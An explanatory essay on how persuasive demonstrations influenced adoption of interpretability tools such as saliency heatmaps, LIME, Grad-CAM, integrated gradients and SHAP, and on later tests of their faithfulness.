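# How persuasive demonstrations shaped which interpretability tools researchers adopted

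## Interpretability tools and what it takes to trust one

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what neural networks compute and why they produce their outputs. An explanation of a network can look right but be wrong. When researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked their language model Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model had instead used one path to estimate roughly how large the sum was and another to work out its last digit, then combined the two to get 95.

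Many interpretability tools became known through a persuasive demonstration, such as a picture, an interactive page or a single worked example. Tests of whether the tools accurately described the model tended to come later. This raises the questions of whether the demonstrations determined which tools researchers adopted, and whether researchers stopped using any of them once test results were available.

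The addition case is also a demonstration of the tracing method that Anthropic used. Readers who accept that Claude's account of its arithmetic was wrong are relying on the method's explanation instead. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may add artifacts.

### What there is to explain

An image classifier is a program that assigns labels to images. Given a photograph of a cat on a sofa, it might answer "cat". Its input is a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. It calculates a score for every label it knows, such as cat, dog and sofa, and answers with the highest-scoring label. The classifier in this example is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic. A computer adjusted the network's settings by working through many labelled photographs, without anyone writing rules for recognising a cat.

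The smallest unit in the chain is the neuron. It takes in some numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and passes the total through a simple function f:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice of f turns every negative total into zero. The activation is the neuron's response to this photograph and changes with the next one. The weights hold what the network learned in training and stay fixed afterward. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the pixels as input, each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the scores.

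A gradient measures how much one number in the chain would change if another changed slightly. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the score for "cat" by 0.002, the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel is about 0.2. Training depends on gradients. The computer works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affects the network's error, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Abdalla's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* (2021), in the magazine The Gradient, explains how researchers applied the same procedure to the pixels. This gives every pixel a number for its influence on the score, and colouring the photograph by those numbers makes a heatmap.

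A language model such as Claude is also a neural network, but its input is pieces of text rather than the classifier's pixels. It is trained to predict the next word, and it writes by doing this repeatedly.

The people who hold the model can see all of this arithmetic and print every weight. But there are far too many weights, and a single one means almost nothing, so the printout does not show whether the network answered "cat" because of the cat or because of the sofa. The difference can matter a good deal. If the only orange objects in a set of training photographs are basketballs, a classifier may learn to call everything orange a basketball, and it will still score well on test photographs from the same collection. The example comes from an essay by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who was also among the first to doubt that the field's explanations could catch such errors.

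### Plausible and faithful

Suppose a tool returns a heatmap of the cat photograph with the ears in red. A viewer would naturally conclude that the network recognises cats by their ears.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, an engineer can train a second network on reasons that people wrote, then use it to supply a reason for each of the model's outputs. Those reasons will read well, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the model reached its outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful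 explanation for the model's actual grounds.

Viewers cannot tell whether a heatmap is correct by looking at it more closely. They can check the classifier's answer because they can see that the photograph shows a cat. To check the heatmap, they would need a correct one to compare it with, which nobody has. Anyone who already knew how the network arrived at "cat" would not need the tool. Viewers instead compare the heatmap with their own idea of what makes something a cat. If the network had relied on the sofa, a faithful heatmap would highlight the sofa and look like a mistake to them.

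The choice of examples can make this worse. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, printed two maps of the evidence for labels on the same photograph, one for the correct label, "Siberian husky", and one for "transverse flute". The maps looked essentially the same. Researchers presenting a method usually show only the map for the correct label, which Rudin called misleading, since readers don't see the maps for other labels.

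People can work better with an explanation than without it even when the explanation is false, so measuring their performance doesn't solve the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight is false as an account of what the model relied on.

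So tests of faithfulness have to be indirect. Researchers check for something that should be true if the explanation is faithful. They may compare explanations of two models that make the same predictions, assuming that the models reason alike, or explanations of two similar inputs that led to similar outputs. They may also blank out the parts of the photograph that the heatmap ranks highest and see whether the score for "cat" drops. Each test is only as good as the assumption behind it, and Jacovi and Goldberg, who collected these assumptions, did not vouch for all of them. Blanking out, for instance, relies on each part of the input contributing independently of the rest. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) used a cruder check, the randomization test, which replaces the learned weights with random ones to see whether the explanation changes. The worry behind that test still applies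 to newer tools. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gathers reports of most families of tool now in use producing plausible explanations for random networks.

An explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out, so it will be wrong somewhere. Rudin argued that if explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, users don't know which tenth are wrong, so for serious decisions they should use models simple enough to read directly. Jacovi and Goldberg accepted the premise but proposed judging faithfulness by degree, for a particular model, task and kind of input. They also argued that the interpretability of readable models needs to be tested too. Rudin's advice is strong where a short rule does as well as a complicated model, as in Rudin's example of a three-rule model that predicts rearrest from age and past crimes as accurately as a commercial product. Language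 models have no readable equivalent, so the graded standard is more practical for researchers studying them.

### Early warnings

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers wanted interpretable models for different and sometimes unrelated reasons, disagreed about what made a model interpretable, and often declared their own models interpretable without justification. In the later magazine version, Lipton argued that either everyone agreed on a definition but nobody had written it down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it had "a quasi-scientific character". Lipton concluded that it was ill-defined.

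Part of the confusion was between models whose workings a person can follow and explanations added after training, which researchers call post hoc. Heatmaps and most of the tools that later became famous are post hoc. Lipton thought such explanations could be informative even without showing how a model works. But discussion of the pictures focused on their form and appeal and lacked "a rigorous standard of correctness". Without such a standard, Lipton warned, developers who keep adjusting a tool until its users are happy may unintentionally end up with one that gives plausible but misleading explanations.

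Eight months after Lipton's first version, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, counted more than 20,000 publications on interpretability from the previous five years and found little consensus on what it was or how to evaluate it. Researchers largely relied on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". Doshi-Velez and Kim thought people's reactions were a fair first check, since explanations are for people, but those reactions could not establish which of two tools was better or whether a tool that worked in one setting would work in another.

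They proposed three levels of tests as a remedy. At the highest level, experts use the explanation in their real work, such as diagnosing patients. At the middle level, lay people do a simplified task. The lowest level involves no people and uses a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses. Tests at the middle level can easily end up measuring plausibility again. One suggested experiment asks people which of two explanations is better, which measures how convincing each one is. Another gives people an explanation and an input and asks them to predict the model's output. This is a much better test because researchers can run the model and check the predictions.

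### What would show that a demonstration mattered

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the visual appeal of many methods can create a false sense of comprehension and so serve as "an accelerant for unverified approaches". Their evidence that visual appeal attracts researchers is weaker than their argument about its dangers. They point to the large number of papers that study or apply heatmaps, but a tool could become just as popular because it is quick and free to use.

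Timing would be better evidence. If a demonstration drove adoption, use should rise after it appeared and before anyone published a test of the tool. The evidence would be stronger if the rise came before anyone could download the code, but demonstrations and code are often released together. Abdalla's history, for example, compares heatmaps of a Doberman and comes with a code notebook and a live page for trying a method. Abdalla co-founded Gradio, whose software produced the interactive figures.

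The reasons researchers give in papers and surveys are also some evidence of why they adopted a tool. Respondents to the survey by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cited ease of use and popularity more often than rigour. But people may not notice that a picture won them over, and citing popularity leaves open why the tool became popular. Passing remarks can show which demonstrations people remembered. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a short post about Anthropic's 2025 research, Willison introduced the research as the follow-up to "the delightful Golden Gate Claude", a public version of the model that Anthropic had altered to dwell on the bridge. He clearly remembered the demonstration, but his remark doesn't show that it led anyone to adopt a tool.

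The most convincing evidence that good pictures influenced adoption would come from comparing tools with similar resource requirements, code and backing, only some of which had good pictures. Nobody has run that experiment, and history offers few clean pairs. Histories of the field are also biased toward the claim, because they leave out tools that had excellent pictures but were never adopted.

Other causes could have produced the same spread:

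- Free code. If this did the work, use should follow the release of a software library, whatever the pictures were like.
- Low cost. Covering up 100 regions of a photograph one at a time takes about 100 times as long as a single prediction, while a basic gradient heatmap needs one backward pass.
- Prestige, of a laboratory or a person. The sign would be that tools from the same source all do well, including the dull ones.
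- Funding. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI. Its call for proposals included a chart in which more accurate models were less explainable, and Rudin pointed out that no data lay behind it. Anyone who believed the chart had a reason to fund explanations of complicated models over simpler models.
- Regulation. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected European Union law to require explanations of some automated decisions by 2018. Pressure of this kind calls for an explanation without favouring any one tool.
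- No alternative. For large models, as Moshkovitz and colleagues note, post hoc methods are often the only ones available.

The lack of alternatives matters especially after a tool fails a test, because people who keep using it may be ignoring the evidence or may have nothing better. The causes also reinforce each other. A rich laboratory can pay for a beautiful interactive page, and free code lets thousands of users make their own demonstrations. The question for any given tool is therefore how much of its adoption the pictures explain after accounting for the other causes.

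### Dates

| Year | Tools and demonstrations | Criticism and calls for tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Gradient heatmaps for image classifiers | |
| 2015 | Google's "Inceptionism" images, altered to excite chosen parts of a network | |
| 2016 | Grad-CAM, a heatmap for a chosen label; LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction | Lipton |
| 2017 | SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which also score parts of the input; feature visualization, which computes an image that strongly activates a neuron | Doshi-Velez and Kim |
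| 2018 | | *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*; Rudin |
| 2019 | | Dispute over attention maps, which display how a language model weighs other words |
| 2020 | Circuits, small groups of connected components said to do one task | Jacovi and Goldberg; Leavitt and Morcos |
| 2023 | Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a few active features | |
| 2024 | Golden Gate Claude | |
| 2025 | Circuit tracing in Claude | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |

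Two prominent teams have since changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to work aimed directly at practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) described a similar move at Anthropic, from seeking a full account of a model's mechanisms to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

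## Heatmap methods and the examples that made them popular

Heatmaps, also called saliency maps, come from attribution methods, which score each part of an input by how much it mattered to a model's output. Researchers published most of the well-known methods between 2013 and 2017. Every paper included pictures, but the other evidence varied widely. The guided backpropagation paper offered only example images. The plain gradient was also supported by a contest result, and Grad-CAM and LIME by user studies. The integrated gradients and SHAP papers relied mainly on axioms, which are rules that any good attribution should obey.

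### Heatmaps from gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the score for one label. In a linear model this is easy, because the model multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, and the size of the weight gives the pixel's importance. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but a linear model can approximate it close to one particular photograph, I₀:

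S(I) ≈ w·I + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

S is the score for the label, I is the list of pixel values, and w holds one gradient for each value. A colour pixel has three values, so Simonyan and colleagues gave it the largest of its three gradients, ignoring the sign:

heat(pixel) = max(|w_red|, |w_green|, |w_blue|)

Without the signs, a hot pixel may be one that would raise the score if it got brighter or one that would lower it.

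Their figure shows maps for test photographs that they selected at random rather than hand-picking successes. They also entered the maps in a 2013 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where programs had to draw a box around each object. They used a standard segmentation step to extend the highlighted areas, and their boxes had an error rate of 46.4%. The winner's rate was 29.9%, but the winner had trained on boxes, while their network had trained only on labels. The result is evidence that the maps find objects, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because a faithful map of a network that relied on a background object, such as a sofa, would score badly.

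Plain gradient maps are grainy. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, got cleaner pictures by changing what happens at each neuron on the way back from the score to the pixels. A signal arrives at the neuron from the layer above, and a rule determines whether it continues. The plain gradient passes the signal on only if the neuron was active for this photograph. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), had introduced a method now known as the deconvnet, which passes on only positive signals. Guided backpropagation applies both conditions:

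| Neuron's activation | Signal from above | Plain gradient passes | Deconvnet passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| 5 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | +3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A negative signal means the neuron lowers the score, so the rule discards evidence against the label at every layer. The result is no longer a gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged, so it doesn't measure how the score would change if a pixel changed.

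"Striving for Simplicity", the paper that introduced guided backpropagation, was mainly about whether image networks could do without pooling layers. It reported error rates on three collections of images for that question. For the new heatmaps, it printed examples and described them as "sharper" and "cleaner" than those of earlier methods, without any measurements. Later tests found that guided backpropagation ignores much of what a network has learned.

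Guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map whichever label it is used to explain. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) showed this with one photograph of a cat and a dog. Guided backpropagation highlights both animals whether the label is "tiger cat" or "boxer", while the Grad-CAM method highlights the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer".

Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. The neurons there form grids, and each grid responds to one pattern wherever it occurs in the photograph. Call the k-th grid Aᵏ and the label's score y. The method first averages the gradients over all positions in a grid, which gives the grid a single weight. It then adds up the grids using those weights and sets negative totals to zero:

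αₖ = average over positions (i, j) of ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Selvaraju and colleagues used networks whose grids measured 14 by 14, so the heatmap is blurry when stretched over the photograph. To recover detail, they multiplied it by the guided backpropagation map. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog.

The Grad-CAM paper supported its cat-and-dog picture with two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small tasks. In the first, 43 workers saw heatmaps of photographs that contained two kinds of object and had to say which one the heatmap highlighted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would give about 50%. In the second, 54 workers compared heatmaps from two networks that had given the same correct answer and rated which network seemed more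 reliable on a scale from −2 to +2. On average, they favored the more accurate network by 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

These studies measure whether people can read the maps and draw a sensible conclusion. Selvaraju and colleagues recognised that faithfulness was a separate matter and tested it by covering patches of 2,510 photographs and measuring how much the score changed. Guided Grad-CAM tended to highlight the patches that changed the score most, with a rank correlation of 0.261 (1 would be perfect agreement), against 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that their maps were more faithful than those of all existing methods, which may be right, although a correlation of 0.261 is still weak.

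The Grad-CAM researchers also altered the photograph so that the network assigned over 99.99% probability to "airliner" and almost none to "tiger cat". Grad-CAM still located the cat, which they counted as robustness. The result could equally be a warning that a convincing map for "cat" can appear even when the network assigns that label almost no probability.

### The husky in the snow

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to a model's gradients or weights. It changes the input, watches the output and fits a simple model to the results. For a photograph, the steps are:

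1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score for the label.
4. Give copies that are closer to the original more weight.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which patches are present, using at most K patches.

The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

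where x is the original photograph, z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which patches remain, f is the classifier's score and g is the linear model. D measures the distance between copy and original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The patches with the largest positive weights in g become the explanation.

The fit is only meant to hold near x. Ribeiro and colleagues also pointed out that it cannot explain some behaviour. For example, if a classifier labels every sepia photograph "retro", no patch of the image is responsible for the label. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took them about ten minutes.

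LIME's best-known example is a classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues made it bad on purpose by hand-picking 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations, eight of which were correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow, which the classifier labeled a husky, and a husky on snow, which it labeled a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations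 and answered again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had named snow or the background as something the classifier might be using.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change in the students' judgments is large, though Ribeiro and colleagues noted the small sample. Some of it may come from seeing the photographs twice, since no control group saw them again without explanations. Every student judged a bad classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same kind of explanation would have reduced their trust in a good one.

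The bigger limitation is that the experiment doesn't show how often LIME would uncover a flaw that nobody suspected. The experimenters had planted the snow, knew that LIME could highlight it, and included two mistakes that revealed it. Twelve students worked out the flaw from the photographs alone. Someone checking a real classifier doesn't know what is wrong or which of thousands of predictions to examine, and the flaw may not appear as a patch of the image. The experiment shows only that LIME can make a simple flaw obvious to trained people who are already looking at the right cases.

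The same paper contains stronger evidence that is harder to show in a picture. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple, readable classifiers that used no more than ten words of any product review, so they knew which words each explanation should include. LIME recovered over 90% of these words. This tests faithfulness directly, but only on models that were already easy to understand.

Ribeiro and colleagues also applied LIME to a classifier with a flaw they had not planted. The classifier separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and was 94% accurate on test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Ribeiro and colleagues then made a cleaner version of the classifier and asked Mechanical Turk workers to choose between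 the two. The cleaner version did worse on the old test (88.6%) but better on a fresh set of web pages (69.0% against 57.3%). Workers who saw explanations usually picked the cleaner version, whether the explanations came from LIME or a cruder method, though they did so more often with LIME.

### The tag on the horse photographs

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, found a similar flaw in images. It treats the score as a quantity to share out. Starting from the output, each neuron divides its share, R, among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

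Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributed to neuron j, usually its activation times the weight between them. If a neuron has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' shares add up to the score.

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used LRP to compare a deep network with an older type of image classifier, the Fisher vector model, on the public PASCAL VOC 2007 image collection. The network had a higher average precision over 20 kinds of object, at 72.12% against 59.99%, but the two were almost level on horses, at 81.60% and 80.45%. Judging by those scores alone, both could recognise a horse.

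In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), heatmaps suggested that two models used different evidence to recognise horses in photographs. The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's heatmap centred on the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag there, a line of text crediting the photograph's origin. The test photographs came from the same collection, so the tag helped the model on those too, and its accuracy did not reveal the problem.

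Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the explanation without relying on the heatmap. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector model's score fell sharply, while the deep network's score barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

This is much better evidence than the husky example for the claim that heatmaps can find unknown flaws. Nobody had planted the tag, researchers had used the collection for years without noticing it, and experiments confirmed that the model depended on it. But this is only one success, and the flaw was compact and easy to recognise once highlighted.

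The same study found a second flaw that was harder to see. The deep network accepted only square photographs, so the software padded the others at the edges. Around pictures of aeroplanes, the padding mostly continued the plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object, searching for problems, and missed this one. They found it only when a program shrank the heatmaps to a common size and grouped those with similar patterns, and one group turned out to be about the borders.

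The Grad-CAM paper includes an example that falls between the husky and horse examples. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 image-search results for each, and it scored 82% on a more balanced test set. The heatmaps centred on faces and hair. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of photographs the same, accuracy rose to 90%. They had not planted the bias, but they had chosen a task where a gender stereotype was an obvious possibility, and counting the men and women in the training photographs would have revealed the imbalance without a heatmap.

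### Arguments from axioms

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, largely gave up on testing heatmaps by experiment because they could not think of a test that separated a bad method from a bad model or an unnatural input. Blanking out the hottest pixels may lower the score because the heatmap is right, or because the network was not trained on photographs with holes in them. If a heatmap spills outside the object, the method may be wrong, or the network may really be using the background. The researchers instead wrote down axioms and looked for a method that satisfied them.

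One axiom, sensitivity, concerns an input that differs from a neutral reference input in one feature only. If the outputs differ, that feature must get a score other than zero. The plain gradient fails. Take a network with a single input that computes

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method assigns x no attribution, even though only x could have raised the output. Guided backpropagation fails for a similar reason. LRP violates a second axiom, implementation invariance, which requires two networks that always give the same outputs to get the same attributions, however they are built.

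Integrated gradients satisfies both. It moves in a straight line from the reference input x′ (for photographs, usually a black image) to the real input x and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the small network above, with x′ = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is ½, and multiplying by 2 gives x a score of 1, the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs at x and x′. In practice, a computer approximates the integral using 20 to 300 steps along the line.

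The result depends heavily on the reference image. With a black reference, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for any black pixel, so the method gives that pixel no credit even if the network recognises an animal by its black markings. Sundararajan and colleagues said that random noise would represent the absence of an object just as well, but that black may produce cleaner pictures of edges. Appearance therefore had some influence even on a method derived from axioms.

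"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also used pictures to argue for integrated gradients. One figure compares the method with a plain gradient method on several photographs, including one of a fireboat, and the paper says that the new maps better reflect the distinctive features. Another marks the visible damage in a photograph of a retina and shows that the heatmap highlights it. Both comparisons test whether the heatmaps look plausible. A less striking example is more informative. In a network for screening molecules, the method gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours. That looked wrong, and the researchers traced it to a fault in the network's design that they had not known about.

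Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their axioms from game theory. Shapley values are a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the features of an input as the team and the model's output as the winnings. For a model with M features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the model's expected output when only those features are known. The last bracket is the change in expected output when i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change in expected output from adding feature i when features are added in a random order.

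One of Lundberg and Lee's examples is a sickness score that equals 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, adding fever first raises the score by 5, while adding it after cough lowers the score by 3. Fever is credited with the average of these two changes, which is 1. Cough is also credited with 1, and together they add up to the patient's score of 2.

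Lundberg and Lee proved that within a broad class of methods, which includes LIME and LRP, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores account for the full output, missing features score zero, and a feature's score can't fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features. They also showed that LIME produces Shapley values if its distance weights, which had been a matter of judgement, are replaced with the right formula. They had set out an early version of this unification in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016).

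SHAP's evidence included human judgments as well as theory. Thirty people divided up a sickness score and 52 divided up prize money among three players, and their answers agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME or another rival, DeepLIFT. This is a fair check for a model simple enough for anyone to understand, but it doesn't carry over easily to opaque networks. The theorem behind SHAP applies to exact values, which require every combination of features, and the number of combinations doubles with each added feature. The usual software estimates these values, often by assuming that the features are independent.

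The axioms leave room for disagreement. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, because raising the 3 would change nothing. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 until both numbers have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues, who gave this example, admitted that preferring one answer was "somewhat subjective". We know exactly how this model works, so the two methods disagree about what credit means, which more proofs won't settle. The original proofs also needed repair. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers had found counterexamples to the claim that integrated gradients was unique, and they supply four new sets of axioms that do single it out.

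### Who used the heatmaps

The record of adoption is patchy and consists more of individual uses than of counts. Leavitt and Morcos list nine papers from 2016 to 2019 that applied heatmap methods to medical imaging. Five are from 2016 or 2017, so some researchers were using heatmaps in a sensitive field before the best-known test of them, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, appeared in 2018. But Leavitt and Morcos chose their examples to make a point, and a list of nine can't show how fast use was growing.

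The effect of the pictures on adoption can't be separated from the effect of the software. The Grad-CAM paper links to its code, a live demonstration and a video, and the SHAP paper links to its code on the first page. By 2017, Lundberg and Lee could compare SHAP with LIME by running LIME's open-source version. Integrated gradients hardly needed a release, since a programmer could write it as a short loop around a standard gradient command. By 2021, a single free package covered several of the methods, and the history of heatmaps in The Gradient could draw on it.

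Researchers also adopted methods because they were useful. The same history describes Grad-CAM as "quite popular" and attributes this to its flexibility, since it also works on networks that write captions or answer questions about images. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) describes SHAP as one of the most used approaches, especially in biology and medicine, even though it is very slow. Much of the data in those fields comes in tables, where a demonstration on a photograph of a cat and a dog is irrelevant and a method that handles any kind of model has an obvious advantage.

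Guided backpropagation is the strongest example of the influence of pictures, because they were the only evidence for it. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) covered it within two years of its introduction. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) still used a variant to explain how a network determines a photograph's correct orientation, five years after the 2018 test.

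Guided backpropagation can be compared fairly cleanly with a rival, the deconvnet, which works in nearly the same way and takes about as much computation. In the Mechanical Turk study by Selvaraju and colleagues, workers identified the object 53.33% of the time with deconvnet pictures and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation pictures, though the researchers found the latter "more aesthetically pleasing". When each method was combined with Grad-CAM, both scored 61.23%. Selvaraju and colleagues chose guided backpropagation for the combination because its pictures had less noise and fewer artifacts. This was one team's decision, but everyone who later ran Guided Grad-CAM was also using guided backpropagation.

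## Tests of whether heatmaps describe the model

Most of the well-known tests of heatmaps appeared between 2017 and 2019, when researchers were already using the methods. The testers had no correct heatmap to compare against, so they changed something they controlled, such as the network's weights, the photograph or the training data, and checked whether the heatmap responded as a faithful one would. Some of the testers had also built heatmap tools. Been Kim of Google co-wrote four of the critical papers and had helped create SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of a photograph.

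### Randomizing what a network has learned

A heatmap that explains a network should change when the network's learned weights do. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, with random numbers one block of layers at a time, starting with the block nearest the output. After 17 steps, they had replaced all the learned weights. At each step, they redrew the heatmap for the same photograph and compared it with the original heatmap. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others unchanged, and repeated the tests on small networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothes.

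They measured the similarity of two heatmaps in four ways:

- the rank correlation between the pixel scores, keeping plus and minus signs
- the same correlation without the signs
- SSIM, a standard index that compares two pictures patch by patch
- the correlation between the edge directions in the two maps

To check the four similarity measures, the researchers compared heatmaps from three gradient-based methods with random noise. The average score on each measure was within 0.005 of zero, so a high score means that two maps look alike.

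The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed as the learned weights were replaced with random ones. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed nearly the same even when every weight was random.

A very small network shows how this can happen. It has two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and two neurons:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ = 3

h₂ = 2x₁ − 0.5x₂ = 1

output = h₁ − h₂ = 2

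Each neuron passes its total through a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Both totals are positive here, so the ReLU doesn't change them. A small increase in x₁ raises h₁ by the same amount and h₂ by twice as much. Since h₂ is subtracted in the output, the gradient for x₁ is 1 − 2 = −1. For x₂ it is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal going back to h₂, so only h₁ contributes and the map is (1, 1).

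Now change the weight on h₂ from −1 to −5:

| Weight on h₂ | Output | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | (−1, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| −5 | −2 | (−9, 3.5) | (1, 1) |

The output changes from positive to negative, but the guided map stays the same. The map also gives x₁ a positive score in both networks, although raising x₁ lowers the output in both.

The guided map would change if the weight on h₂ became positive or if h₁ weighted its inputs differently, so the method uses some of what a network has learned. In a deep network, though, much of the map is an outline of the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues cite a mathematical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet seem to partly recover the input image.

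Adebayo and colleagues made the same point with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no neural network, but its pictures looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps, especially those from guided backpropagation. They explained the resemblance using a one-layer network that slides a single small filter over the photograph. In a plain area, such as sky, the neurons around each pixel are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same score. At an edge, the states differ and so do the scores. The outline of a bird therefore appears in the heatmap even if the filter is random, and a viewer who recognises the bird may assume that the network recognised it too.

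Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, and the outline of the bird stayed visible after several blocks had been randomized. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when computed on absolute values, but when computed on signed values it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Grad-CAM's pass also depended on the measure, because its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed about as high as guided backpropagation's.

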